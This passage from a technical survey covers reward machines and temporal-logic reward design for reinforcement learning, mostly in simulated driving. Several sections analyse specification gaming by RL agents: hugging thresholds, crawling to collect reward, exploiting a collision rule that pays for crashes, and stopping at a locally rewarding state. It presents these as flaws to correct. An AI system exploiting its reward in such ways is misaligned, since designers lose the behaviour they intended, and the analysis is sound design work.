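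The product state that Adalat and Belardinelli define contains the states of the environment and the monitor, but not the values in the registers. The agent can therefore receive a reward of either 3.04 or 1.13 for the same upright pole, depending on a past lean that the agent has no record of. Adding the register values to the agent's input would make the reward predictable again.

Graded monitors did better than true-or-false monitors in 11 of 12 simulated tasks, none of them realistic driving, as measured by how much of the task the agent completed, averaged over training. The gain was large in two tasks. On Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-part pendulum, completion was 4.8% with the true-or-false monitor and 94.8% with the graded one. On a single pendulum, it was 45.0% and 72.1%. In the other nine tasks where grading helped, the gain was seven percentage points or less. The Acrobot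 result overstates the effect of grading, because the graded monitor also had an extra term for upward speed and a weight of 50 on reaching the target, against 10 for the true-or-false monitor.

The standard hand-written rewards did better than the graded monitors in nine of the 12 tasks. Some of those rewards used information that the agent could not observe, while Adalat and Belardinelli used only what it could. Frozen Lake, a grid with holes in the ice, was the only task where the graded monitor did worse than the true-or-false one, with completion of 59.0% against 62.2%. The researchers explain that in grid worlds a simple measure of distance ignores obstacles and draws the agent towards dead ends.

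### Agents that stay just inside a threshold

A true-or-false condition gives the agent no reason to do better than the threshold. *Structured Reward Shaping using Signal Temporal Logic specifications* (Balakrishnan and Deshmukh, 2019) describes this problem in a version of cart-pole. The standard reward there is 1 per step while the pole is within 12 degrees of upright and the cart is within 2 units of the centre, and −10 otherwise. An agent can let the cart drift slowly to one side and still get the full reward if the episode ends before the cart reaches the limit. In a 500-step episode, the cart can drift by almost 0.004 units per step.

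Balakrishnan and Deshmukh note that if the limits are tightened to fix this, the agent finds too few states that give any reward and takes longer to train. They instead use a formula requiring that the pole always stay within 2 degrees and the cart within 0.5 units, and that the cart always eventually be almost still. "Eventually" allows the cart to move when it has to, but not to keep drifting.

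The new reward scores the formula over windows of 15 steps, so the agent receives it during the episode. It also replaces the minimum with a product and the maximum with a sum. A product changes whenever any of its factors changes, which reduces masking, although a factor close to zero still hides changes in the others. With this reward, the agent learned early in training to balance the pole for longer. Because the new reward changed the limits, the treatment of speed and the scoring at once, the experiment cannot show which change helped most.

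Gu's safety condition has the same weakness. With a threshold of six metres, it rates a car following at 6.1 metres as safe as one following at 60. At 30 metres per second, a car covers 6.1 metres in a fifth of a second. An agent with any reward for progress will tend to follow as closely as the threshold allows, so the threshold should be a distance the designer would accept as the car's usual gap. That distance should grow with the car's braking distance. A graded condition also encourages a wider gap, but its reward needs an upper limit, or the car will keep falling back to increase it.

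When the car drives close to a threshold, the condition can also flicker between true and false. Suppose successive readings of the gap are 6.2, 5.9, 6.1, 5.8 and 6.3 metres. The condition changes four times in five readings, though the situation on the road has hardly changed and the differences may be sensor noise. If the automaton gives a bonus for returning to safety, the agent can collect it repeatedly by staying near the threshold.

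Engineers often deal with flicker by using two thresholds. The car is labelled unsafe when the gap falls below six metres and safe again only when it exceeds seven, so the same five readings produce one change. The program has to store the car's last label, which an automaton state can do. The drawback is that a car that has started to back off is still labelled unsafe at 6.5 metres.

### When the labels are wrong

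A wrong label can affect rewards long after the reading that caused it, because it can put the automaton in the wrong state. In the stop-line machine described earlier, one false "halted" label moves the machine to the "has stopped" state. The car can then drive into the junction without stopping and earn +1 instead of −10, even if all later readings are accurate.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this in a small simulated driving task in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*. The agent drives along a road to fetch a package and then returns home. If it runs a red light on the way, it gets a delayed penalty. It has only a forward-facing camera, so it cannot see the light when it reverses through the junction. During training, the rewards come from the true labels, but the agent has to estimate the machine's state itself.

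The simplest method took the most likely label at each step and updated the machine as if the label were certain. Agents trained this way often reversed through the red light to save time. They had no way to represent that they might have just broken the rule.

Tracking probabilities can fail too. Li, Chen and colleagues give the example of a mining robot that gives a square a 30% chance of containing gold. If the robot treats each dig there as independent evidence, its estimated probability of having found gold rises to 51% after two digs, and to 1 − 0.7ᵏ after k digs. But the square either contains gold or does not, so digging again adds no information. A car that analyses twenty nearly identical camera frames of the same shadow could become overconfident in the same way.

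Training a network to predict the machine's state directly from the whole history of observations worked best. In all the tasks, an agent using this method performed nearly as well as one with perfect labels. However, the network needs training runs with the correct machine states, and Li, Chen and colleagues caution that some transitions may be too rare to learn. In driving, the rare transitions include collisions and near misses, which matter most.

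Rare events are hard to label reliably, even with a very accurate sensor. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* gives the example of a sensor that is right 99% of the time, both when an event occurs and when it does not. If the event occurs in 2 of 108 locations, a detection is correct only about 65% of the time. By the same calculation, if a car were dangerously close to something in one of every thousand readings, a detection would be correct only 9% of the time. An automaton that treated every detection as correct would then penalize safe driving in most of the steps it labeled "unsafe".

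The same paper presents a method that learns the machine from noisy labels. It samples several plausible versions of each recorded run and searches for a small machine that fits the more certain ones. Agents that used the learned machines did about as well as agents with handmade machines. But the method assumes that the agent knows for certain when an episode has ended and whether it succeeded. That is realistic for a crash or an arrival, but a car gets no such signal when it has followed another too closely for a few seconds.

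## Arranging the conditions into states

Three true-or-false conditions give eight possible combinations. The designer has to decide which combinations should share a reward, and whether the reward should also depend on what happened earlier in the drive.

### Gu's four states

Gu sorts the eight combinations into four states. In the starting state, S1, the car drives normally and all three rewards grow. The comfort reward falls in S2, the progress reward in S3 and the safety reward in S4. Each state has a guard, which is the condition for entering it:

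| State | Meaning | Guard | Combinations covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | Normal | safe, progress and comfort all true | 1 |
| S2 | Uncomfortable | safe and progress true, comfort false | 1 |
| S3 | Not progressing | safe true, progress false | 2 |
| S4 | Unsafe | safe false | 4 |

The guards set the order of priority. An unsafe car is in S4 whatever its progress and comfort, because the guard for S4 depends only on safety. A car can be in S3 only if it is safe, and in S2 only if it is both safe and progressing. Comfort therefore affects the reward in only two of the eight combinations, and the designer doesn't have to choose a weight carefully to achieve this.

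However, the guards determine only which goal counts at each reading, not how many seconds in S1 make up for one second in S4. An agent may still accept a short time in S4 in return for a long time in S1, unless the rewards in the states prevent it.

This arrangement has an advantage in an emergency. Suppose the safety threshold is six metres and a lorry cuts in five metres ahead. The car enters S4, where its comfort and progress totals stay the same, so it can brake as hard as necessary without losing comfort reward. Under Gu's hand-weighted reward, it would lose a point at every step of hard braking, if the comfort condition counts braking at all.

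The disadvantage is that the reward does not discourage unnecessary discomfort in S4. A violent swerve and a smooth lane change earn the same reward if they get the car away from the lorry equally quickly. Likewise, in S3, a car reversing out of a blocked road is not penalised for doing so roughly.

The boundary between states can also affect when the car brakes. If the car brakes hard seven metres behind the lorry to avoid getting too close, it is in S2 and loses comfort reward. At five metres it is in S4, where the same braking loses no comfort reward. The agent must therefore lose more reward for time in S4 than it saves by braking there, or it may learn to brake late.

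Ranked states are easy to extend. To place traffic rules between safety and progress, the designer adds one state for "safe but breaking a rule" and requires the rules to hold in the guards of S1, S2 and S3. The automaton then has five states for 16 combinations of conditions. But a strict ranking can be too rigid. A car behind a broken-down van may have to cross a solid line to make any progress, and Gu leaves open how a reward automaton should allow a car to break a minor rule for an important objective.

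### When the reward needs memory

An if-then rule could choose among Gu's states without using the previous state: S4 if the car is unsafe; otherwise S3 if it is not progressing; otherwise S2 if the ride is uncomfortable; otherwise S1. Even the progress condition needs no extra state, because the labelling function takes the car's positions before and after each step as input. A single state could therefore give the same rewards, as with the highway machine described earlier.

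The four states in Gu's design are names for combinations of conditions. The only exception is his collision rule, whose effect depends on how much safety reward the car has accumulated. The names make the priorities easy to see and let a model checker refer to each state.

A designer can test whether a reward needs memory by imagining two drives that have reached the same situation. If some sequence of moves, made identically in both drives from there, should earn different rewards, the automaton needs a separate state for each drive. Otherwise, one state is enough for both.

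Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*, give the example of a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. Suppose the car can either circle the block or visit the station, and its score is its average reward per step over an endless drive. A car that visits once and then circles forever averages the reward for circling, and so does a car that never visits. Without memory of past visits, no choice of rewards can make the first car score higher. A machine with three states (no visits, one visit, more than one) can do this by giving a reward only in the one-visit state.

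Tasks with a fixed order need memory too. *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Symbolic Automata-encoded Objectives* (Balakrishnan, Jakšić and colleagues, 2022) uses an automaton for visiting regions A, B and C in that order. It needs one state for each region still to be reached and one for "finished", because the right move from a given position depends on which regions the agent has already visited.

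Rules about duration need the most states. Suppose the designer wants to tolerate up to nine readings in a row below the safe distance, but penalize every further reading in that run. The machine has to count from zero to nine, which takes ten states if the rewards are on transitions. If the rewards are on states, as in Gu's automaton, S4 becomes ten states, one for each count from one to nine and one for ten or more, which makes 13 states with S1, S2 and S3.

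The rule "stop for three seconds, then go" works the same way. At ten readings per second, the car has to be stationary for 30 readings, so the machine needs 31 states to count from zero to 30. At 100 readings per second, the same rule needs 301 states. The stop-line machine described earlier needed only two because one stationary reading was enough.

Adding memory does not always require more states. The two-threshold remedy for flicker needs to store only whether the car last counted as safe, and Gu's automaton already records this by whether it is in S4. The designer only needs to use one threshold in the guard for entering S4 and the other in the guard for leaving it.

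### One machine, several machines or a compiled formula

A single machine with ranked states suits goals that depend mainly on present conditions. With three goals it has four states, and each further goal adds one. The main drawback is that it records only the most important violation, so a car that is both too close and turning too sharply looks the same as one that is only too close.

Another option is to run a separate machine for each goal. MoVEMo, a reward design for simulated car racing, runs six automata in parallel. An engineer can test each machine alone, and all the violations remain visible. However, this design loses the priorities, because each machine produces its own reward. If the designer adds the rewards up, the result is another weighted sum, with the problems described earlier.

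The number of combined states can also grow quickly. The designer has to draw only 45 states for the ten-state counter of unsafe readings, the 31-state stop rule and the four-state counter of harsh braking mentioned earlier, but these can occur in up to 10 × 31 × 4 = 1,240 combinations. With 10,000 environment states, a learner that stores a separate value for every combination could need 12.4 million entries per action. A neural network doesn't need a separate entry for each combination, because it can take the three machine states as separate inputs.

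A designer can combine the two approaches. Small machines count and output conditions such as "too close for ten readings", which a ranked machine takes as input along with the ordinary conditions. The ranking stays easy to see, and only the goals that need memory add to the size.

A third option is to write a formula and let software compile it into an automaton. This avoids mistakes in drawing the transitions by hand, but a small change to a formula can make the automaton much larger. For example, a rule might allow a car to change lanes only if it was signalling throughout the previous ten readings. The automaton then has to count consecutive readings with the signal on, from zero to ten, which takes 11 states. If the rule requires that the car was signalling exactly ten readings ago, the automaton has to store whether the signal was on at each of the last ten readings, which takes 2¹⁰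 = 1,024 states. In the worst case, the number of states grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula.

Compilation does not rank the goals either. A formula that joins safety, progress and comfort with "and" is false if any one of them fails, whether the failure is an uncomfortable drive or a crash.

It also leaves open how much reward each state should give. The simplest choice is a single reward for completing the task. Balakrishnan and colleagues prove that this is correct for episodes of limited length without discounting. If the agent receives a reward of d the first time it reaches an accepting state, and nothing otherwise, its expected return is

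d × (probability of completing the task)

so the policy with the highest return also has the highest chance of success. But an untrained agent may go through many episodes without ever receiving the reward, which makes learning slow.

### Formulas about endless drives

The guarantee is harder to keep when a drive has no end. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) proves limits on both the rewards and the learning algorithms for such drives.

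Their result about rewards concerns discounting. Suppose a car gets a reward of 1 for arriving and the discount factor is 0.99. A risky road takes 10 steps and has a 90% chance of success, so its expected return is 0.9 × 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.81. A safe road always leads to the goal but takes 100 steps, so its return is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. The agent takes the risky road, although the safe one is more likely to satisfy the formula "eventually at the goal". Raising the discount factor to 0.999 reverses the choice, but the problem returns if the safe road takes 1,000 steps.

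Alur and colleagues show that for any discounted reward machine and any discount factor, some set of transition probabilities makes the highest-return policy worse at reaching the goal than another policy. The same is true of "always safe". The designer usually doesn't know the probabilities in advance, so cannot choose a discount factor that is certain to work.

Averaging the reward over time solves the problem for these two formulas. For "always safe", a two-state machine can give 1 per step until the first violation and 0 forever after. The long-run average is then 1 for a drive without a violation and 0 for any other, so the expected average equals the probability of staying safe. Alur and colleagues prove that this approach fails for "infinitely often at the depot" if the machine reads only the conditions and has to work in every environment. Le and colleagues later showed that a machine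 built for a particular set of environment states and actions can handle every LTL formula, and that building it doesn't require the transition probabilities.

Alur and colleagues prove that no learning algorithm has a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee for safety formulas over endless runs, although such algorithms exist for discounted rewards. With high probability, an algorithm with this guarantee produces a nearly optimal policy in all but a limited number of attempts. The limit depends on the numbers of states and actions, the size of the formula and the required accuracy, but not on the unknown transition probabilities.

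A road with two lanes shows why. One lane is safe, and the other has a one-in-a-million chance of a crash at every step. A car that stays in the dangerous lane forever will crash with probability 1, so choosing that lane is the worst possible mistake. Yet after 100,000 steps there, the agent still has about a 90% chance of having seen no crash. A longer test would help with this road, but if the risk were one in a billion, 100 million steps would be no more informative. For any number of test steps fixed in advance, some risk is small enough that the agent would probably not detect it, but would still cause a crash eventually with probability 1.

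Learning is still possible without a fixed limit. Le and colleagues give an algorithm that converges to an optimal policy for any LTL formula, but nobody can say beforehand how long it will take. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026) gives a more direct method with a similar guarantee for "eventually" formulas, and notes that the method can be extended to LTL. PAC guarantees for general LTL formulas require some knowledge of the environment, such as its smallest transition probability.

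These limits are less severe in practice because real drives end. Over 10,000 steps, the dangerous lane has about a 1% chance of a crash, so an agent that chooses it loses one percentage point of safety instead of all of it. A fixed number of samples can guarantee that much accuracy. But a crash on one drive in a hundred would be unacceptable, and learning to avoid much smaller risks takes many more samples.

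### Rules with time limits

A machine that counts readings needs more states whenever the sensor gets faster. *About Time* (Roy, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) avoids this with timed reward machines, which have clocks as well as states. A transition can require a clock to be above or below a number, and can reset it to zero. The three-second stop rule then needs only two states. The clock starts when the car stops and resets if the car moves off too soon. Entering the junction earns the reward only if the clock has reached three seconds.

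The agent also has to see the clock, so the learning problem does not shrink as much as the diagram. With whole-number clocks, the clock values simply become part of the product state. Roy and colleagues also study real-valued clocks, grouping together values that satisfy the same guards and will do so in the same order as time passes. They tested both types on a simulated taxi with two sets of timing rules:

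| Rules | Clock | Environment states | Machine states | Product states | States visited in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | Whole numbers | 500 | 6 | 51,000 | 1,050 |
| Set 1 | Real values | 500 | 6 | 1,402,500 | 3,148 |
| Set 2 | Whole numbers | 500 | 5 | 127,500 | 910 |
| Set 2 | Real values | 500 | 5 | 23,358,000 | 2,990 |

Training took between 50 seconds and six minutes. The agent visited only a small fraction of the product states, mainly because it could never reach most of them.

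Real-valued clocks can make a large difference when timing has to be precise. In one small example, the agent has to wait for more than zero but less than one time unit. Waiting for 0.1 units gives a return of about 11.1. With whole-number clocks, the agent can wait only for zero or one unit, and the return is about −3.7 or −4.1. The example has no optimal policy, because a shorter wait is always better but not waiting breaks the rule, so the agent can only get close to the upper limit of 11.3.

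Another experiment compared a single reward for completing the task with rewards along the way. The taxi had to pick up a passenger after at least 12 time units, visit a green zone within the next 15 and reach the destination within another 15. Under these timing rules, the agent did not reliably learn the task from the final reward alone, but it did when it was also rewarded for meeting each rule.

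It is unclear how well these methods would work in traffic. Roy and colleagues ran all their experiments in simple grid worlds. They let the agent choose how long to wait before each action, and their model keeps the environment unchanged during the wait. This is reasonable for a taxi on an empty grid, but on a road the other vehicles would keep moving.

Bozkurt and colleagues start from an STL formula instead of a handmade machine. Their software turns the formula into an automaton that can split into several copies. Each copy has its own clock, and every copy has to succeed. The reward machine keeps a list of the copies and gives it to the agent as memory.

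In their example, the agent has to reach the region between positions 3 and 5 eventually, and return within one time unit whenever it leaves. The main copy watches for departures, and each departure starts a new copy as a timer. The method also allows for uncertainty near the boundary. Position 3.1, for instance, counts as 60% inside the region. Half of the remaining 40% goes to a new timer and half stays with the main copy, which must watch for later departures. The reward is 0.1 times the total share in the main copy and in timers that have met their deadline:

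| Step | Position | Main copy | Timer 1 | Timer 2 | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.0 | none | none | 0.10 |
| 2 | 3.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 running | none | 0.08 |
| 3 | 5.0 | 0.6 | 0.1 running, 0.1 met | 0.2 running | 0.07 |
| 4 | 3.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 missed, 0.1 met | 0.2 met | 0.09 |

At step 1 the agent commits to following the rule starting with the next reading, so its position does not count yet. By step 4, timer 1 has run for 1.2 time units. The share that was still running has missed its deadline and can never earn a reward again, so the agent can get at most 0.09 per step from then on.

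Bozkurt and colleagues prove that any policy with the maximum expected return of 1 satisfies the formula with probability 1. But the return is 1 only if the agent earns the full reward at every step. On a task such as "visit A and then B", the agent cannot earn the full reward before it has completed the task, so the guarantee does not apply.

They tested the method in five simulations: a cart with a pole, and four tasks with robotic arms or hands. In the easier version, the agent had to visit a region on one side and then one on the other, without going too far in either direction. The harder version also required it to return to the centre within 30 steps of each visit. The other methods gave the agent its last 5, 50 or 500 signal values, or a neural network with its own memory, and used robustness as the reward.

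On the easier task, the new method quickly reached a success rate of 100% and did better than the others in four of the five simulations. On the harder task, it stayed at or near the best possible success rate, while the other methods did much worse. A version with true-or-false conditions succeeded about as often, but usually by smaller margins. The agents differed in both their memory and their reward, so the experiment does not show how much each contributed to the improvement.

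The list of copies can grow without limit, so Bozkurt and colleagues capped it at 50. When the list is full, the method drops any new timer and the agent permanently loses the corresponding share of the reward. The rule they tested doesn't need this much memory, because returning to the centre satisfies every running timer at once. Only the oldest deadline matters, and a hand-designed timed machine could track it with a single clock. They did not compare their method with such a machine. A designer with a few simple time limits could try one first, and use the general method for formulas whose timers cannot be merged.

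## Setting the reward in each state

The guards encode the ranking of the goals, but the agent optimizes only the rewards attached to the states, so badly chosen rewards can lead it to favor a lower-ranked goal over a higher one.

### Three running totals

Gu keeps a running total for each goal. In every state, each total rises by one per unit of time, falls by one or stands still. The agent's objective is the plain sum of the three totals, so the last column shows what each state is worth to it:

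| State | Safety | Progress | Comfort | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1, normal | +1 | +1 | +1 | +3 |
| S2, uncomfortable | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| S3, not progressing | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| S4, unsafe | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The progress and comfort rewards stay fixed in S4 because Gu wants no reward to grow while the car is unsafe. Otherwise, gains in these rewards could offset the loss of safety as it happens.

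Here is a run of 20 steps, with one step per unit of time and all totals starting at zero. Each row gives the totals at the end of its last step:

| Steps | What happens | State | Safety | Progress | Comfort | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | Open road | S1 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 |
| 9–10 | The car takes a bend too sharply | S2 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 26 |
| 11–14 | It waits at a red light | S3 | 14 | 6 | 10 | 30 |
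| 15–17 | A lorry cuts in too close | S4 | 11 | 6 | 10 | 27 |
| 18–20 | The gap opens again | S1 | 14 | 9 | 13 | 36 |

The scheme works well at a red light. A waiting car loses reward for progress but gains reward for safety and comfort, for a net gain of 1 per step. A car on the blocked road described earlier therefore doesn't build up a penalty that it could escape by crashing.

However, these rewards no longer rank progress above comfort. S2 and S3 are both worth 1 per step, so an agent has no reason to prefer either a rough ride forward or a comfortable wait. Weighting safety by 10, progress by 5 and comfort by 1 would restore the ranking, making the four states worth 16, 14, 6 and −10. But the designer would then be choosing weights again, which the automaton was supposed to make less important.

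Safety is also for sale. Freezing the totals in S4 stops new reward but leaves the old reward in place, and the sum in the example is still 27 after three unsafe steps. (Gu has a query that looks for this kind of compensation before training.) Nor does freezing prevent the agent from accepting danger now for reward later. Suppose a parked van narrows the lane. The car can wait behind it for the remaining n steps and earn n. Or it can squeeze past, spending k steps in S4 and the rest in S1, and earn

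3(n − k) − k = 3n − 4k

Squeezing past the van earns more reward whenever n > 2k, where n is the number of steps left in the drive and k is how many of them are spent too close to the van. Three steps too close are therefore worthwhile if more than six steps are left, counting those three. If the reward in S4 were −100 per step instead of −1, the same three steps would be worthwhile only if more than 154 steps were left, which is about 15 seconds at ten steps per second.

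In an ordinary learning library, the reward at each step should be the change in the totals, which is the last column of the first table. If the program returns the totals themselves, the agent receives each step's reward again at every later step. In a 20-step run without discounting, a normal first step would then count for 60 and a normal last step for 3.

### Slow cars earn the most

Progress is either true or false in Gu's automaton, so a car moving at walking pace earns as much reward per second as a faster one. The slower car earns more over a whole drive because it takes longer to finish.

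Suppose the goal is 100 metres away, the episode lasts 100 seconds, and each total changes by one per second. A car driving at 10 metres per second arrives after 10 seconds with a sum of 30. It can't get any closer, so it spends the other 90 seconds in S3 and finishes with 120. A car driving at 1 metre per second stays in S1 the whole way and finishes with 300. If the episode ended on arrival, the difference would be larger, because the faster car would finish with only 30. Gu's hand-weighted reward includes a bonus of 100 for progress in the goal area, but his automaton has no similar bonus.

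The car can move as slowly as rounding allows and still count as making progress. Gu's software stores distances as scaled whole numbers, normally to four decimal places, so getting 0.0001 units closer since the last reading is enough.

The obvious remedy is to reward the distance covered. The highway machine of Yan and colleagues comes close to this by rewarding speed in its safe states. Graded conditions would also distinguish very slow driving from brisk driving, and Adalat and Belardinelli found that their graded monitors also shortened training in some environments.

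Besides grading progress, the designer has to give zero reward when safety and comfort hold and a penalty when they don't. Suppose progress earns 1 per metre and the episode ends on arrival. If safety and comfort also earn a positive reward, both cars get 100 for progress, but the crawling car gets another 200 for 100 seconds of safety and comfort, and the faster one only 20. With zero reward for safety and comfort, both cars get 100 in total, and discounting favours the one that gets it sooner.

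### The collision rule

A collision needs a stronger response than the ordinary loss in S4. In Gu's text, a collision divides the safety total by a large number, such as 100, but in his automaton diagram it subtracts 100, which has a very different effect.

| Safety total before the collision | After dividing by 100 | Change | After subtracting 100 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 | −495 | 400 | −100 |
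| 50 | 0.5 | −49.5 | −50 | −100 |
| 0.5 | 0.005 | −0.495 | −99.5 | −100 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −100 | −100 |
| −20 | −0.2 | +19.8 | −120 | −100 |

Division makes the penalty proportional to how safely the car has driven so far. A crash in the first second carries almost no penalty, and neither does a second crash soon after the first, since the first reduces a total of 50 to 0.5. When the total is negative, a crash earns a bonus. A car that has spent 30 steps too close to other vehicles and 10 at a safe distance has a safety total of −20, and it gains 19.8 by hitting something, more than it would gain from six steps of normal driving. This incentive is especially dangerous because a car with such a record is already in heavy traffic or driving badly.

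The product state does not include the safety total, so the agent also cannot distinguish a crash with a reward of −495 from one with a reward of +19.8. Adding the total to the agent's input would let it distinguish them but would not remove the bonus.

Subtraction is better because the loss is always 100, whatever came before. The loss is still small, since 51 normal steps, each earning 2 more than standing still, outweigh it. Gu points out that the collision rule is unnecessary if a shield, a component that removes unsafe actions before the agent can choose them, already prevents every collision. Without such a shield, the designer has to work out how large the penalty should be.

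### Calculating the penalty

The calculation has to allow for a delay, because a collision can become unavoidable well before it happens. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) gives the example of a car so fast and so close to a pedestrian that braking no longer helps. Let H be the largest number of steps that can pass between the point where a collision becomes unavoidable and the collision itself. Every step before a collision earns a reward between rₘᵢₙ and rₘₐₓ, and every step from the collision onwards earns a reward of −C, forever.

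At best, a choice that leads to a collision earns the maximum for H steps and then pays the cost:

[rₘₐₓ(1 − γᴴ) − Cγᴴ] / (1 − γ)

At worst, a choice that keeps the car recoverable earns the minimum for ever:

rₘᵢₙ / (1 − γ)

Safe choices always win if the second figure is larger than the first, which rearranges to

C > (rₘₐₓ − rₘᵢₙ) / γᴴ − rₘₐₓ

Most driving simulators end the episode at a collision and charge a single penalty. The equivalent single penalty is C / (1 − γ).

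Gu's states earn between −1 and 3 per step. A car travelling at 14 metres per second, about 50 km/h, and braking at 7 metres per second squared needs two seconds to stop. At ten steps per second, H is 20, and the penalty has to exceed these values:

| Discount factor | Smallest sufficient penalty |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1,720 |
| 0.9 | 299 |
| 0.99 | 189 |
| 0.999 | 1,081 |

The crash penalty has to be large at both the lowest and highest discounts in the table. With a discount of 0.8, a crash 20 steps ahead counts for only about 1% of its nominal penalty, so it barely affects the agent's choices. With 0.999, the crash counts for nearly its full penalty, but rewards far in the future also count and might outweigh it.

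These figures are conservative because they come from comparing the best drive that ends in a crash with a safe drive spent entirely in S4. A car that can always stop at a safe distance earns at least 1 per step, or at least 100 in total with a discount factor of 0.99. Twenty normal steps before a crash earn only about 55. If the car can always stop safely, losing the reward from the rest of the drive would be enough to deter a crash without any penalty.

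In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) prove more generally that if there is an upper limit on the time between failure becoming unavoidable and failure occurring, some finite penalty makes every optimal policy safe. Raising the penalty further doesn't change which safe policy is best. The designer often can't calculate the smallest such penalty, since that requires knowing the states from which failure is unavoidable. Massiani and colleagues still advise against choosing an enormous penalty just to be sure it is large enough, because it can discourage exploration and make the learning problem numerically difficult.

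Thomas and colleagues avoid choosing C by hand. Their algorithm recalculates it during training from the smallest and largest rewards seen so far, and uses a learned model to look ten steps ahead. On simulated robots whose main task was to move forward without falling or flipping over, the algorithm performed about as well as several model-free methods, with far fewer safety violations.

The guarantee is weaker for some popular algorithms that also reward the agent for keeping its actions random, including the one Thomas and colleagues built on. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) proves that, for these algorithms, a large enough penalty brings the policy within any chosen tolerance of safety, as long as that tolerance is greater than zero.

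### When a crash is only possible

Thomas et al. and Massiani et al. assume in their calculations that the same action in the same situation always has the same result, so an action either leads to a crash or doesn't. On a real road, the outcome depends on what other drivers do, and dangerous manoeuvres usually end without a crash.

Suppose overtaking gains g in reward and adds a probability p of a crash that costs K altogether. Overtaking has the higher expected return when

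g > p · K, or p < g / K

If overtaking replaces ten steps of waiting in S3 with ten normal steps, g is 20. With K at 10,000, the agent overtakes as long as the added risk is below one in 500. With K at a million, that threshold falls to one in 50,000. No finite K brings it to zero, so a larger penalty makes the agent more careful but never makes safety a strict priority.

A designer can at least choose the threshold and then calculate the penalty from it, by reversing the risk calculation of Knox and colleagues. At 14 metres per second and ten steps per second, a kilometre takes about 714 steps and earns about 1,430 more than standing still. If the designer will accept at most one collision per million kilometres, the penalty has to be about 1.4 billion, ignoring discounting. A penalty that large makes learning difficult when a normal reward is 3 per step. The agent might also never experience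 a crash in training, as on the two-lane road described earlier.

Penalties also give poor control over how much risk the agent takes. Massiani and colleagues construct a small example in which the best policy within the risk limit takes a risky action 10% of the time. The agent always takes the action if the penalty is below 10 and never takes it if the penalty is above 10. At exactly 10, all frequencies give the same return, so the algorithm may settle on any of them instead of the intended 10%.

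*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) shows that the problem is using a single number at all. The paper defines a preference called "Safety First", under which any chance of the unsafe outcome is worse than every safe alternative. For example, a driver might prefer a fast safe drive to a slow safe drive, and either to a crash. If each outcome has a finite value, then at some small probability of a crash, the fast drive is exactly as good as the slow one. With values of 3, 1 and −K, that probability is 2 / (3 + K). Safety First allows no such probability, because the fast drive is better than the slow one if it carries no risk of a crash and worse if it carries any.

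So no single-number reward can express this preference in every situation. Expressing it takes two numbers, the probability of staying safe and the expected reward, and the expected reward matters only between options that are equally safe.

An agent that took Safety First literally, though, would rarely drive, because every journey carries some risk and staying parked nearly always carries less. Passengers accept a small risk in order to arrive, but a designer who sets a finite penalty often accepts a much larger one without having calculated it.

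### Staying where the reward is good enough

Badly chosen rewards can undermine progress as well as safety. An agent may stop partway through a task because the state it has reached already gives a high reward. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé, 2026) reports this problem in one of three simulated tasks.

The reward machines change state when the robustness of an STL formula passes a threshold. The final robustness is unknown during a run, so a monitor calculates its lowest and highest possible values. If a car has to keep more than six metres away for ten steps, and its smallest margin in the first three is one metre, the final robustness can be at most 1 but may still be much lower. A transition can fire as soon as one of these bounds passes the threshold. The agent observes the machine's state and, for formulas that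 cover a short time, the robustness as well. Several machines can run in parallel, and the program takes a weighted sum of their rewards.

The first task was to pick up a key and open a door in a grid of rooms. The machine had three states: no key, holding the key, and door open. For each grid size, Gómez Ruiz and colleagues trained five agents with the machine and five without it, using PPO, a standard algorithm. These are the average scores on the environment's own reward, which is close to 1 for opening the door quickly and 0 for failing. The last column follows from the published averages and spreads, which are consistent with each agent either learning the task well or scoring zero.

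| Grid size | With the machine | Without it | Agents that learned without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 6 | 0.95 | 0.18 | 1 of 5 |
| 7 × 7 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 5 of 5 |
| 8 × 8 | 0.96 | 0.77 | 4 of 5 |
| 9 × 9 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 4 of 5 |
| 10 × 10 | 0.97 | 0.77 | 4 of 5 |
| 11 × 11 | 0.98 | 0.39 | 2 of 5 |
| 12 × 12 | 0.98 | 0.20 | 1 of 5 |

The machine made learning more reliable on every grid except the 7 × 7 one, where all the agents also learned without it. The benefit was largest on the 12 × 12 grid and almost as large on the 6 × 6 grid. The poor result without the machine on the smallest grid is probably due to chance, since there were only five agents. The agents with the machine had a different reward and also saw which stage they had reached, so the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two differences.

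The second task was a harder version of cart-pole. The cart had to move left to region A, then right to region B, and stay there without dropping the pole. The agent received a reward of 1 per step at first, 2 per step after reaching A and 10 per step while in B. An episode lasted up to 500 steps.

Some of the agents reached A and stayed on that side, with a return of about 800. A cart that reaches A at step 200 and balances there until the end earns exactly 800. Crossing the track would raise the reward from two to ten per step, but an agent in training may drop the pole on the way. Suppose a successful crossing takes 100 steps and a failed attempt ends immediately. With the paper's discount of 0.99, and ignoring the time limit, staying is worth 200 and a successful crossing about 493. The agent should therefore stay unless at least 41% of its attempts succeed. If it rarely tries to cross,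 it doesn't get the practice it needs to reach that rate.

Gómez Ruiz and colleagues added a second machine to end such episodes. It checks a "stuck" formula, which is true if the cart stays left of centre for 300 steps, starting at some point between steps 100 and 200. All ten agents they trained with this machine eventually reached a return of about 3,000.

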